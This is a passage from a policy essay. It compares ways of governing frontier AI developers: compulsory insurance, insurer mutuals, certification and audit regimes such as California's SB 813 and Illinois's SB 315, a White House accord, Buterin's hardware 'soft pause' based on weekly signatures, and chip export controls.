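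Open-weight developers would have a further problem, because insurers usually sell cover for a limited period and can change the terms at renewal. Once people have downloaded a model, they can keep using it for years after the developer's policy ends. An insurer might charge for all the harm that strangers could do with it in that time, or refuse to cover publication at all.

The premium also depends on liability law. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*, argue that compulsory insurance does little if companies are not liable for the harm they cause. If the victims in the example could expect to recover only a tenth of their losses, the fair premium for full cover would fall from $100 million to $10 million. The insurer would then have no financial reason to insist on a $50 million precaution. The company would still need the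 insurer's permission, but that permission would be much weaker evidence that its model was safe.

### Companies that insure themselves

A rich company can sometimes meet an insurance requirement by setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent, without persuading an outside insurer to cover it. Trout says Google and Microsoft already insure themselves this way, and he expects the largest AI companies to do the same if the law lets them.

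The same law would then treat large and small companies very differently. A large company would fund its own insurance subsidiary, which could hardly refuse to cover it, while a start-up would have to satisfy an independent insurer. In effect, only companies too poor to insure themselves would need a licence. Trout thinks this would severely weaken competition, and that smaller companies would either go without cover or pay exorbitant premiums.

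Trout concluded, to his own surprise, that companies' inability to pay for the damage they do is not the main problem at the frontier. He puts more weight on the race for customers, the overconfidence of founders, and the fact that competitors share the benefits of one company's safety research. A captive insurer, a subsidiary that answers to the company's own executives, would do little about any of these. It could be harmless if inability to pay were the only problem, because a company with $500 billion of its own at risk already has a reason to buy the $50 million precaution.

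He would therefore forbid captives. That would treat companies more equally, but it would also give insurers more power by making the largest companies depend on them. Governments would probably remain outside the scheme, since they usually pay for their own losses instead of buying insurance. In that case, compulsory insurance would not address Buterin's worry about militaries.

Insurance can also help small companies compete. Weil and colleagues point out that it lets companies too small to insure themselves take on uncertain AI projects. A large customer may also be more willing to buy from an unknown start-up if an insurer covers the product. These benefits do not require a law that makes every developer buy a policy.

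### The AI insurance market in 2026

In January 2026, Trout described the market for AI insurance as young and uneven. Some insurers had begun to exclude AI risks from their ordinary policies as losses grew, and Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, had prepared new exclusions for generative AI. Start-ups such as Armilla AI, Testudo, Vouch and Trout's own employer were competing to provide dedicated cover or to help insurers price it. Much of their business came from companies that wanted reassurance before buying an unproven AI product.

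The largest developers had more trouble finding cover. Trout reported that OpenAI and Anthropic could not buy enough because insurers were unwilling to cover multibillion-dollar lawsuits. Those lawsuits involved much less harm than the catastrophes that worry AI safety researchers. Existing policies almost certainly exclude losses from warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and critical infrastructure failure, and they limit the payout on a single claim.

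In his 2025 paper, Trout thought a few insurers might offer several hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover if the law required it, but that the market would probably fail much beyond $500 million. A $500 million policy would pay half a per cent of the damage in the $100 billion example. Tran notes that governments often act as reinsurer of last resort when a catastrophe's possible losses exceed what private insurers will cover. A government in that position could demand a say over who got the cover and on what terms.

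Neither California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act nor the EU's AI Act requires developers to carry insurance, but it is compulsory for some uses of AI. California, for example, requires companies that test or operate driverless cars on public roads to have $5 million in insurance, a bond or proof that they can insure themselves. They also need a state permit, so here too insurance is required in addition to a licence.

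### A single insurer for frontier AI

Trout's proposal for compulsory AI insurance, the most developed so far, would create a single gatekeeper. It would require a few frontier developers to carry a minimum of about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, including those that insurers normally exclude. The developers could not use captive insurers, and their insurer would need a high financial-strength rating.

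Because ordinary insurers would probably not sell such a policy, he wants the AI companies to form a mutual, a non-profit insurer that its customers own. If they failed, the government could force insurance companies to provide the cover through a joint pool, much as American Nuclear Insurers was formed. He expects either body to have a monopoly.

Trout sees the monopoly as an advantage for a reason that comes from a dispute over whether insurers make their customers safer. In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that insurers often have better information than governments and could give people better incentives to be careful. They count the licensing of conduct among a regulator's tasks. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are sceptical. Trout reports their argument that an insurer that spends money on making a customer safer may lose that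 customer to a competitor, which can offer a lower premium because the risk has fallen.

Trout cites studies which found that insurers without competitors invest more in preventing losses, and he says that even the sceptics accept that specialised insurers can be effective. If this is right, a monopoly insurer is the most likely to make AI safer, but a developer it refused would have no other insurer to turn to. Competition protects a dissident from one insurer's prejudice, though it also gives insurers less reason to invest in safety.

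Under Trout's plan, a frontier developer would need a licence from a single private issuer with wide power to set conditions. Capture would be a serious danger if that issuer were a mutual, because today's leading developers would own the body that decided what their next competitor had to pay and which precautions it had to take. North Carolina's dentists were in a similar position when their board stopped non-dentists from whitening teeth. Trout suggests that frontier companies could lend engineers to the mutual, which would give it badly needed expertise but might also let those engineers examine a rival's models.

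He argues that the mutual could not arbitrarily exclude a developer. No single company would control its board, and American law does not let insurers organise a boycott, although it exempts them from many competition rules. But a newcomer would find it harder to challenge an inflated premium, or a condition that suited the existing companies' methods, than an outright refusal.

Trout also recognises that a monopoly insurer may prefer weak standards if courts apply negligence law, since it can reduce its payouts by keeping ordinary industry practice undemanding. Strict liability would remove this incentive.

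AI companies would own the mutual but not the joint pool, so a new developer seeking cover from the pool would not have to ask its competitors. Trout expects the pool to charge more than the mutual, though, and to invest less in safety. A legislature could also require the pool to insure any developer that met published conditions, much as a shall-issue state must grant a handgun permit. The policy would still be a licence, but the pool would have little freedom to choose among developers, and most of the power would pass to whoever wrote the conditions.

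## Standards, audits and certification

An insurer or jury judging how careful an AI developer was will usually compare its conduct with a published standard. Standards begin as advice, but courts, customers and legislatures can attach consequences to them until few companies can ignore them. If the rules that d/acc supporters accept ever turn into licensing by accident, it will probably be through standards.

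### From advice to a ban

An association of engineers might publish a test for whether a model can help someone design a virus. At first the test would only be guidance, like the AI Risk Management Framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued in 2023, and a developer could ignore it without breaking the law.

The test becomes somewhat more binding if a jury in a negligence case treats it as evidence of reasonable care, though the developer can still argue that its own methods were better.

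Customers can go further by writing the test into their contracts. Visa, Mastercard and other card companies make shops follow a data security standard the companies wrote themselves, and a shop that refuses can lose the ability to take cards. If one hospital insisted on the virus test, a developer that refused would lose only one sale. But only a few cloud companies rent out enough compute to train a frontier model. If all of them insisted on the test, they would be gatekeepers even though no statute mentioned it.

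A legislature might then reward developers that pass. Ohio did something similar for data security in 2018, when it gave businesses that follow a recognised framework, such as one of NIST's, a defence against some lawsuits if hackers steal their customers' data. Lawyers call this kind of protection a safe harbour. An Ohio business can still ignore the frameworks, but it then can't use that defence if it is sued.

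The legislature could also require every large developer to hire an independent auditor to check whether it follows the standard. A developer would fulfil this legal duty by undergoing the audit, even if the auditor found that it did not follow the standard.

The last step is to ban releasing a model without a certificate that it passed. Europe has a similar rule for riskier medical devices, such as pacemakers. Before selling one, the manufacturer needs a certificate from a "notified body", often a private company that a national government has approved as an inspector.

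Both defining features of a licence, a default ban and a prior decision, appear only at this last step. Nobody may sell the device without a certificate, and the notified body decides beforehand whether the manufacturer gets one. As with compulsory insurance, the issuer can be a private company. A manufacturer can usually choose among several notified bodies, which limits the power of each, but it still needs approval from one of them.

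Power over developers can arise earlier, however. The cloud companies in the example could shut a developer out before any legislature acted, and a generous enough safe harbour could make it very hard for developers to operate without a certificate.

### What a credit rating is worth

In *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (1999), the law professor Frank Partnoy described how an opinion can acquire legal force. Credit rating agencies such as Moody's publish opinions on how likely a borrower is to repay. In the 1930s, American bank regulators began to restrict banks to bonds with good ratings. From 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) used the ratings of agencies it recognised to decide how much capital stockbrokers had to hold, and regulators of insurers and investment funds adopted similar rules.

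A borrower might pay for a credit rating that gave investors no new information, because without one many institutions could not legally buy its bonds, or would have to hold more capital if they did. Partnoy called the valuable right that a rating confers a "regulatory licence". It is not a licence in the strict sense, because the rules restrict the buyers and anyone may still sell unrated bonds.

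Partnoy argued that an agency selling regulatory licences can prosper even if its ratings are poor. The 2008 financial crisis gave his argument some support. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 later lost that rating. In 2010 Congress told federal regulators to remove credit ratings from their rules. Moody's and its two main rivals still issue the great majority of ratings, so ending the legal privilege did not quickly end the market power they had gained under it.

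Partnoy's theory suggests asking whether developers would still pay for an AI certificate if it had no legal effect. If so, the certificate probably gives customers useful information. Otherwise, the certifier is selling legal protection and has less reason to care whether its judgments are right.

### The vote on plastic pipe

Whoever writes a standard can also use it against competitors. The best-known American example concerns conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring in buildings.

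The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, publishes model wiring rules called the National Electrical Code. Many states and cities adopt the code as law with little or no change. In 1980 it approved steel conduit for tall buildings but not plastic. Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, proposed adding it, and one of the association's expert panels agreed. The proposal then needed a majority vote of the members at the annual meeting.

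Allied Tube, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, and other steel interests recruited 230 people to become members and vote no. Allied alone brought 155 of them, including employees who had nothing to do with electrical products and the wife of a sales director. Group leaders directed the recruits with walkie-talkies and hand signals. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

Indian Head sued under competition law. Allied replied that it was only trying to influence the governments that adopt the code, and American law generally protects lobbying even when the lobbyist wants to hurt a competitor. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court rejected that defence by seven votes to two. It left in place a jury's award of $3.8 million, which the law tripled.

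The award covered only the sales that Indian Head lost because the market followed the code voluntarily. Testing laboratories would not normally approve a product that the code did not allow, many insurers would not cover buildings that used it, and many inspectors and contractors would not accept it. Plastic conduit would therefore have been hard to sell even in a town that had never made the code law.

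The association's own board had found that the steel companies got round its rules without breaking them. The companies also argued on safety grounds that burning plastic might give off toxic fumes. In a similar fight over AI standards, a committee might consider a rule that every developer must be able to withdraw a dangerous model. Companies that keep their models on their own servers could sincerely support the rule and also profit from it, since no open-weight developer could comply. Indian Head got its money eight years after the vote, and an AI start-up would probably have closed by then.

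### Dean Ball's optional certificates

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes attaching a large legal reward to certification instead of making developers pay for their customers' misuse. A legislature would create a commission that licenses private regulators. Each regulator would publish its own safety and security standards, certify the developers that meet them and audit those developers once a year. Developers could choose any of the regulators or none.

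A certified developer would get a safe harbour from every tort claim over harm that other people cause by misusing its models. It would remain liable for its own conduct and lose the protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball is open to a weaker version in which the full safe harbour covers only harms below some limit, such as $500 million of property damage. Above that limit, a court might presume that the developer had taken reasonable care but let victims prove otherwise.

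A developer without a certificate may still train and release whatever the law otherwise allows, and victims can sue it as they can today, so the certificate is not a licence for developers. The commission's approval is a licence for the private regulators, because they cannot confer the safe harbour without it.

The more liability a certificate removes, the less voluntary it feels. A developer gains from opting in whenever the certificate, including the precautions it requires, costs less than what the developer would otherwise expect to pay over other people's misuse. If the certificate costs $20 million a year and the expected liability is $100 million, a certified company saves $80 million a year, and an otherwise identical company that no regulator would certify has to compete while bearing that extra cost. A legislature that introduced strict liability would increase the expected liability,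 making the certificate harder to refuse without changing the law on certification.

By the same calculation, a start-up with $10 million in assets and a 1-in-100 chance each year of a ruinous lawsuit expects to lose only $100,000 a year, so it would never pay $20 million for protection. Ball's scheme is aimed at frontier companies, which are mostly rich, but it would give judgment-proof developers little reason to join. Victims of misuse would also lose a defendant who could pay them, and would have to rely on certification having made the misuse less likely.

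### Gillian Hadfield's compulsory market

Ball drew heavily on the "regulatory market" proposed by Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) explains how it would divide the work of regulation between the state and private companies.

The government decides what result it wants but does not tell developers how to achieve it. In her example, an AI model must not make it easier for a terrorist group to develop a biological weapon than it already is with other tools. The government licenses several competing companies, known as regulatory service providers, which turn the goal into tests and procedures. One provider might write a protocol for attacking a model's safeguards and use it on its clients' models.

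Hadfield wants this division because officials know too little about frontier AI to write the technical rules, and the companies that do know enough should not decide how much risk the public accepts. She also thinks nobody yet knows how to regulate these systems well. Competing providers could raise money from investors, hire experts and invent better methods, much as other technology companies do.

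Under Hadfield's outline, every developer the law covers would have to engage a provider and stay in good standing with it, or face penalties. The outline leaves open whether a developer would need the provider's approval before releasing a model. If so, the provider would issue licences, as a European notified body does. If the provider instead inspected models after release, the scheme would be compulsory supervision.

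In both versions, a developer rejected by every provider would be in serious trouble. Hadfield compares the providers with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that regulates American stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision and can expel a firm from the market. That body has a monopoly, whereas a developer rejected by one provider in a regulatory market could try others. If every provider refused, the developer would have no alternative in a regulatory market, but under Ball's plan it could fall back on ordinary liability law.

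Hadfield also proposed a national register of frontier models in 2023, with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly. Developers would confidentially disclose a model's size, training data, known risks and test results, but would not have to meet any standard. Those terms alone would be ordinary registration, but business customers would also face penalties for using an unregistered model, and the government could suspend a registration if it discovered a serious danger. Customers' software might check a model's status at each use, so a suspension could take effect almost immediately.

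Hadfield describes the government's power to revoke a developer's registration as an "off-switch". A developer could enter the market without approval but could stay only while its registration remained in place. Registration, the mildest of Friedman's categories of control, does not include so strong a power.

### Who approves the approvers

Ball and Hadfield would both have officials license the companies that judge AI models, instead of judging the models themselves. This has some advantages. Officials would have fewer companies to watch than if they oversaw developers directly, and an official with a grudge against one developer could not simply reject its application.

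The official could still pressure the private regulators, as New York's regulator allegedly pressured insurers over the National Rifle Association. A certifier whose own licence is coming up for review has good reason to avoid displeasing the commission. Ball tries to prevent this by limiting the commission's powers. It would have several members, some appointed by different branches of government, and would consider only whether an applicant was technically able to do the work. It could investigate and revoke licences, but could not write broad rules of its own.

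Technical ability is a safer criterion than "public convenience and necessity", the test that kept new American airlines out for decades, but it is imprecise because nobody has settled what a competent evaluation of a frontier model looks like. Much of the necessary expertise is also inside the frontier companies. Ball suggests making certifiers' employees sell their shares in AI companies, barring people who recently worked in the industry from certifiers' boards, and capping the proportion of staff who come from it.

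Developers might also choose the most lenient regulator. Under Ball's proposal, if a private regulator negligently overlooks a client's failings, the commission can revoke its licence, and all its clients then lose their safe harbour. A careful company would therefore not want to share a lax regulator with careless companies.

The threat to revoke a certifier's licence works only if the commission is willing to carry it out. If one certifier covered three of the five leading developers, revoking its licence would immediately expose all three to lawsuits, including any that had done nothing wrong. Prosecutors faced a similar problem with accounting firms. In 2002 they charged Arthur Andersen over its work for Enron, and the firm collapsed, leaving only four large accounting firms. Three years later they investigated one of the four, KPMG, but settled, and many observers thought they were afraid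 of leaving only three.

Hadfield concedes that private regulators could be captured but thinks the risk is probably no higher than with public ones, and may be lower. A private regulator can win customers by being cheap and undemanding, but its market share falls to zero if the government finds that it has failed to achieve the required results. It can also afford better experts than an agency whose budget depends on politicians, and its competitors have an incentive to expose it.

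This reasoning is strongest where failures are frequent. A government could count self-driving car accidents under each provider and see within a year or two which provider was lax. Catastrophes are too rare for that. A strict provider's clients might have a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster each year, and a lax provider's clients a 1-in-100 chance. After ten years, the strict provider would have a 99 per cent chance of a clean record and the lax one a 90 per cent chance, so the government would probably see two clean records. To tell the providers apart, it would have to examine their tests, which requires much of the expertise it was hoping to do without.

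Evidence from other industries suggests that competition for clients can lower standards. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), the economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn studied the growth of Fitch, the third large rating agency. As Fitch gained market share, the other two agencies' ratings became more generous and predicted defaults less well.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat points to the cause. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In the experiment, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues changed this arrangement for a random group of factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund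 and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories went on to pollute less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not isolate the effect of letting factories choose their auditors. It does show that private auditors can be honest under the right arrangement. But that arrangement removed the client's choice of auditor, which Ball and Hadfield rely on to keep certifiers efficient and to protect developers from a single hostile certifier.

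### California's voluntary auditors

California came close to enacting a version of Ball's plan. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the source of Senator Jerry McNerney's bill. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he wrote his paper. The reward for certification shrank as the bill moved through the legislature.

In March 2025, California's SB 813 would have given developers immunity from civil lawsuits over harm from certified models (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). By May, certification would only have led courts to presume that the developer had taken reasonable care, and a victim could have rebutted that presumption (California Senate Appropriations Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). The version that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 contains neither provision.

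The final text of the law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must also set out how it will suspend or remove them. The law doesn't limit how many the agency may designate.

SB 813 expressly does not make an audit by one of these organisations a condition of developing, deploying or operating AI in California, nor does it make anyone liable just for failing to meet a standard identified under it. If someone sues a developer that was audited to such a standard, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The audit therefore serves as evidence in court, which is well short of a licence. A victim's lawyer may still ask why a careful company had no audit, and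 that will be harder to answer if all its competitors had one.

Because the certificate confers so little legal protection, the verification organisations will have to sell something that developers or their customers find useful, which Partnoy would presumably approve of. They may charge the companies they assess, though the fee cannot depend on the result. But a developer that dislikes its auditor's findings can hire a different one the next year, as Gujarat's factories could before the experiment.

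The agency must also convene working groups to help identify standards. The groups must include both AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but the law does not set the share of either. Because the agency makes the final decision, no company can determine a standard by packing a meeting with its supporters, as Allied Tube did. But companies that can spare their best engineers for committee work will have more influence than those that cannot.

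A companion law that Newsom signed the same day restricts auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct audits of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors must supply their contact details, their qualifications and an account of their methods. They cannot audit their own work, or staff an audit with anyone who had a major role in the same subject matter at the client during the previous 12 months.

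AB 1405 bars auditors from starting work until they are registered, so a slow agency could delay them. The registration itself looks ordinary, since the statute lists what an auditor must submit and gives no ground for refusing one that has submitted it. The agency can also adopt further professional standards and remove an auditor that breaks the rules, after written notice and a chance to correct or contest the problem. Apart from this serious power of removal, the statute controls auditors lightly. It does not require AI developers to register or get anyone's approval.

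### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois went further in the summer of 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and, by the time they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model, a report summarising its catastrophic risks. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), California and New York are the only other states with such laws, and only Illinois requires an independent audit every year. The law regulates the auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and publication of reports.

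Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the duty to engage an auditor begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. A newcomer can therefore operate as a large frontier developer for up to three months before it has to engage an auditor, which is hard to reconcile with a default ban.

A developer that refuses an audit breaks the law and may face civil penalties. *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, a local My Rewind 93.5 report from before the governor signed it, put the penalties at up to $3 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can seek them, and private citizens cannot sue under the act. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $3 million in less than three hours, so a single fine would be more a nuisance than a prohibition, though repeated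 violations and bad publicity would cost more.

SB 315 thus requires companies to undergo an audit but not to pass it. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes a compliance audit, in which the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act and its own framework. The audit requirement would become a licence if the legislature barred developers from selling a model until an auditor had passed it. The auditors, their standards and the list of covered companies would already be in place, so the change might take only a few sentences.

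Few firms can examine a frontier developer competently, and conflict-of-interest rules will disqualify some of them. A developer that no qualified auditor would accept as a client could not comply. Small companies should mostly avoid this problem. California's frontier law reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Skadden says the Illinois act generally follows the laws of California and New York.

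The act does little to address the fear that government will exempt itself. Latham & Watkins point out that its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. The act may also hand some of Illinois's role to Washington. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the state agency must identify any federal rules at least as strict as its own, and that developers can meet the corresponding Illinois duties by complying with those rules. If Congress required certification before release, a company might meet its Illinois audit duty by obtaining a federal licence.

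### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it as a law, although Trump called it morally binding.

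The accord does not bind developers that did not sign it. A signatory that never appoints an auditor breaks a public promise, and its main penalty is embarrassment in front of a president who buys a great deal of technology and influences export rules, mergers and antitrust cases. That may be a stronger incentive than a $3 million fine. But unlike a published statute, it depends on the president's goodwill, since he can overlook one company's broken promise and make trouble for another that did the same.

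The accord could gain legal force without an act of Congress. The Federal Trade Commission has long treated a company's failure to keep its published privacy promises as a deceptive practice, and it might try the same argument with safety promises. A victim's lawyer could tell a jury that six of the richest companies in the industry had agreed that a careful developer has an outside auditor. A smaller competitor that took no part in the negotiations could then be judged by a standard the six had helped set.

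## Hardware that can be paused

Buterin's fallback, the soft pause, would cut the world's AI compute by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. It acts on the machines themselves, whereas liability, insurance and audits change what a company stands to lose. Buterin thinks a year of wartime effort can achieve as much as a hundred years of complacent work, so people could prepare a great deal even in a short pause. He also thinks a cut of that size could decide whether people win a fast-moving fight against a runaway AI.

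### A signature every week

A digital signature is a number computed from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the secret key can produce it. In Buterin's scheme, every industrial AI machine would contain a trusted chip to check signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of which would have to be independent of any military. Each body would sign a message once a week, and the machine would keep running only if it received all three signatures.

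The message could be as simple as the date. It would not name a machine, so the signatures that kept a university's computers running would also work for Google's and the Pentagon's. A body would start a pause by not signing.

Buterin adds an optional safeguard, in which the chip would also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a public blockchain. Otherwise the three bodies could announce a pause and secretly send signatures to a friendly army. With the safeguard, any signatures the army could use would already be public, so everyone else could use them too.

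He contrasts this with a legal shutdown, which he thinks would slide towards exemptions for armies and other favoured users. On 11 September 2001, American officials ordered about 4,500 civilian aircraft to land, but military and police flights continued. Officials also let a plane carry antivenom to a snakebite victim in Florida. The soft pause would rule out sensible exceptions as well as corrupt ones. A hospital's diagnostic system would stop with everyone else's, unless it could run on ordinary computers.

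An army could still avoid a pause by ordering machines without the trusted chip. The signers could not exempt it, but a government with influence over a chip factory could do so. Buterin suggests random inspections, which would have to cover military sites to solve this problem.

He leaves out consumer hardware to avoid putting kill switches in people's laptops. He also expects the nuisance of going online every week to create pressure against extending the scheme to consumer devices. That seems optimistic, because most phones and laptops already go online many times a day and their owners would hardly notice one more check.

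The scheme would also take years to become effective, since machines already in use would lack the chip. If the world's stock of AI compute doubled every year and nobody retired old machines, the machines without the chip would still provide half of all compute after one year, a tenth after about three years and four months, and a hundredth after about six years and eight months. Retirements would shorten these times. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) puts the life of an AI chip at only a few years. Even so, governments would have to require the trusted chip well before the emergency.

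### One permission for everyone

The soft pause has the first mark of a licence, because the hardware is off by default and needs renewed permission to run. It lacks the second, because the three bodies never judge a particular applicant, so it is not a licence under the strict definition. It is closest to a general permit, which lets anyone who meets its terms go ahead, although this one would expire every week.

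The signers would nevertheless have more power than most licensing offices. They could refuse for any reason unless a treaty limited them. Permission would lapse within days, so they would not need to revoke it. Applicants could not go elsewhere, because no other body's signature could replace a missing one.

They could not single out a target. An official who disliked one company's founder could stop that company only by stopping all its competitors in the same week, along with every bank and hospital that relied on industrial AI. This addresses the worry about officials targeting rivals and dissidents better than any of the mechanisms that work through insurers or auditors.

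It also creates an opportunity for blackmail. A body could refuse to sign until governments gave it more money or lifted sanctions on one of its members. Unlike a corrupt licensing office, which can collect many small favours quietly, a corrupt signer could demand one enormous favour in public. Publicity would discourage some officials, but probably not a government that had decided to use its influence over the body to coerce others.

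Mistakes would also do harm in a different way. A licensing office that wrongly refuses 1 per cent of applicants harms those applicants, but their customers can go elsewhere. If a body wrongly withholds its signature in 1 per cent of weeks, everybody has to stop in those weeks, and customers have no other supplier. When one developer is reckless and the rest are careful, a licensing office could stop only the reckless one. The soft pause would stop them all, so it makes sense only in an emergency serious enough to justify stopping the careful developers too.

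### How many signatures to require

Suppose each of the three bodies wrongly fails to sign in 1 per cent of weeks, independently of the others. Under Buterin's three-of-three rule, the machines run in a given week with probability 0.99³, or about 97 per cent. The chance of no false pause in 52 weeks is 0.99¹⁵⁶, or about 21 per cent, so the chance of at least one is about 79 per cent.

If any two signatures were enough, a false pause would require at least two failures in the same week. The probability of that is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03 per cent, which comes to about 1.5 per cent over a year. To match that yearly risk under the three-of-three rule, each body could fail to sign only about once in 10,000 weeks, or 190 years.

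The stricter rule is much better at keeping a justified pause in place. Suppose each body has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly signing under pressure. Under three-of-three, all three must sign before the machines can run, which happens with probability 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. Under two-of-three, two signatures are enough, and the probability rises to 10.4 per cent.

| Signatures required | Chance of a false pause in a year | Chance that a justified pause fails | Bodies needed to stop all the machines |
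|---|---|---|---|
| Three of three | 79% | 0.8% | One |
| Two of three | 1.5% | 10.4% | Two |
| One of three | 0.005% | 48.8% | Three |

Three-of-three therefore suits someone who fears an unstoppable AI more than a wrongful shutdown. Its weakness is that a hostile government could stop the world's industrial AI by controlling only one of the bodies.

These figures depend heavily on the bodies acting independently. A single cyberattack or diplomatic crisis could stop two of them from signing, which would make two-of-three less reliable than it looks. Either event could also make all three sign during a justified pause.

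A grace period could prevent many accidental pauses without weakening the rule. If machines stopped only after two consecutive weeks without a full set of signatures, and each week's failures were independent, the chance of a false pause under three-of-three would fall from 79 per cent to about 4 per cent a year. A justified pause would start a week later. The grace period would not help if a body deliberately refused to sign.

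The internet already has a similar system. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet addresses, holds regular ceremonies at which trusted people from several countries help sign the keys that protect the address system. In February 2020, staff postponed one by four days because they could not open a safe. Users noticed nothing because each ceremony prepares months of signatures in advance. The bodies in Buterin's proposal could not sign that far ahead without losing the ability to pause hardware quickly.

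Buterin does not name the three bodies or say who would appoint their officials, and each body's internal rules could matter as much as the rule for combining their signatures. One of them could, for example, work like the United Nations Security Council, where any of five permanent members can veto a decision. If that body had to vote each week to sign, one country's veto could stop the world's AI hardware, but if it signed automatically unless it voted otherwise, one veto could prevent it from ever starting a pause. All five permanent members have nuclear weapons, so the non-military body would have to be a different one.

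### Controls aimed at particular users

The soft pause depends on a message that works for every machine. If the message included a machine's serial number, officials could renew one owner's permission and let another's expire. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" to prevent training runs above an agreed size, and includes offline licensing among its tools. Offline licensing makes a chip stop working unless its owner obtains a renewed digital permit for it. When officials decide on each permit, this is a licence in the strict sense, and the hardware could look much the same as Buterin's.

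James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple have proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which would let AI hardware enforce rules about its own use. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) cites them as an example of a control that governments could require on new AI chips. The flexibility is useful because nobody knows which rules will make sense in five years, but it also means the hardware alone does not determine whether the control is a licence. The same hardware might enforce a limit on everyone's training runs one year and a list of approved companies the next, so much of the power would belong to whoever could change the rules.

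Location verification singles out users less directly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes physical inspection and an on-chip mechanism that reports the chip's location. One version of the mechanism times the chip's reply to a message from a computer at a known location. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds of the message being sent, the chip must be less than 300 kilometres away.

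A bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require companies to verify that advanced AI chips stay in authorised places. Nvidia, which designs most of them, objects to "kill switches" and "backdoors". CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill's text rules out reading it as requiring a kill switch or geofencing, which would disable a chip outside a permitted area. A location check works like registration, because officials learn where a chip is but cannot turn it off. Officials give permission earlier, when they decide whether the buyer may have the chip.

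In the United States that official works for the Commerce Department, which issues export licences. Export licences have both marks of a licence, and the department expanded the requirement for them in November 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that may provide computing power to Chinese companies. Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil face additional requirements. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that rented machines abroad supply two-fifths of China's AI compute.

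Shortly before the rule came out, UA.News' *US prepares AI chip licensing for foreign data centers* reported that it would cover data centres or networks with the capacity of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and that existing operators would have 90 days to get licences. That capacity is tiny compared with a frontier developer's. The department had considered controlling rented compute in the mid-2000s, but its lawyers concluded that it lacked the authority. It now claims that authority, although Congress has passed no new act granting it.

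An earlier draft shows what officials might do with so much discretion. In March 2026, The Indian Express' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports* reported that officials were considering requiring foreign countries to invest in American AI data centres or give security guarantees before receiving 200,000 chips or more. Saif Khan, a former national security official, worried that the administration wanted to use the licences as leverage over allies. The government withdrew the draft that month, according to Tom's Hardware's *America's AI chip rules keep changing*.

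The suspension of Anthropic's most advanced models in June 2026 was also an exercise of export control. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* describes a letter from the Commerce Department that restricted foreign access to Claude Fable 5, including access by foreign citizens inside the United States. The model went live on a Tuesday and was offline by Friday. The letter went to one company, and the public could not read it. Buterin's signers would have had to stop everybody's machines to suspend the model, which the public would have noticed.

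### Plan A's two switches

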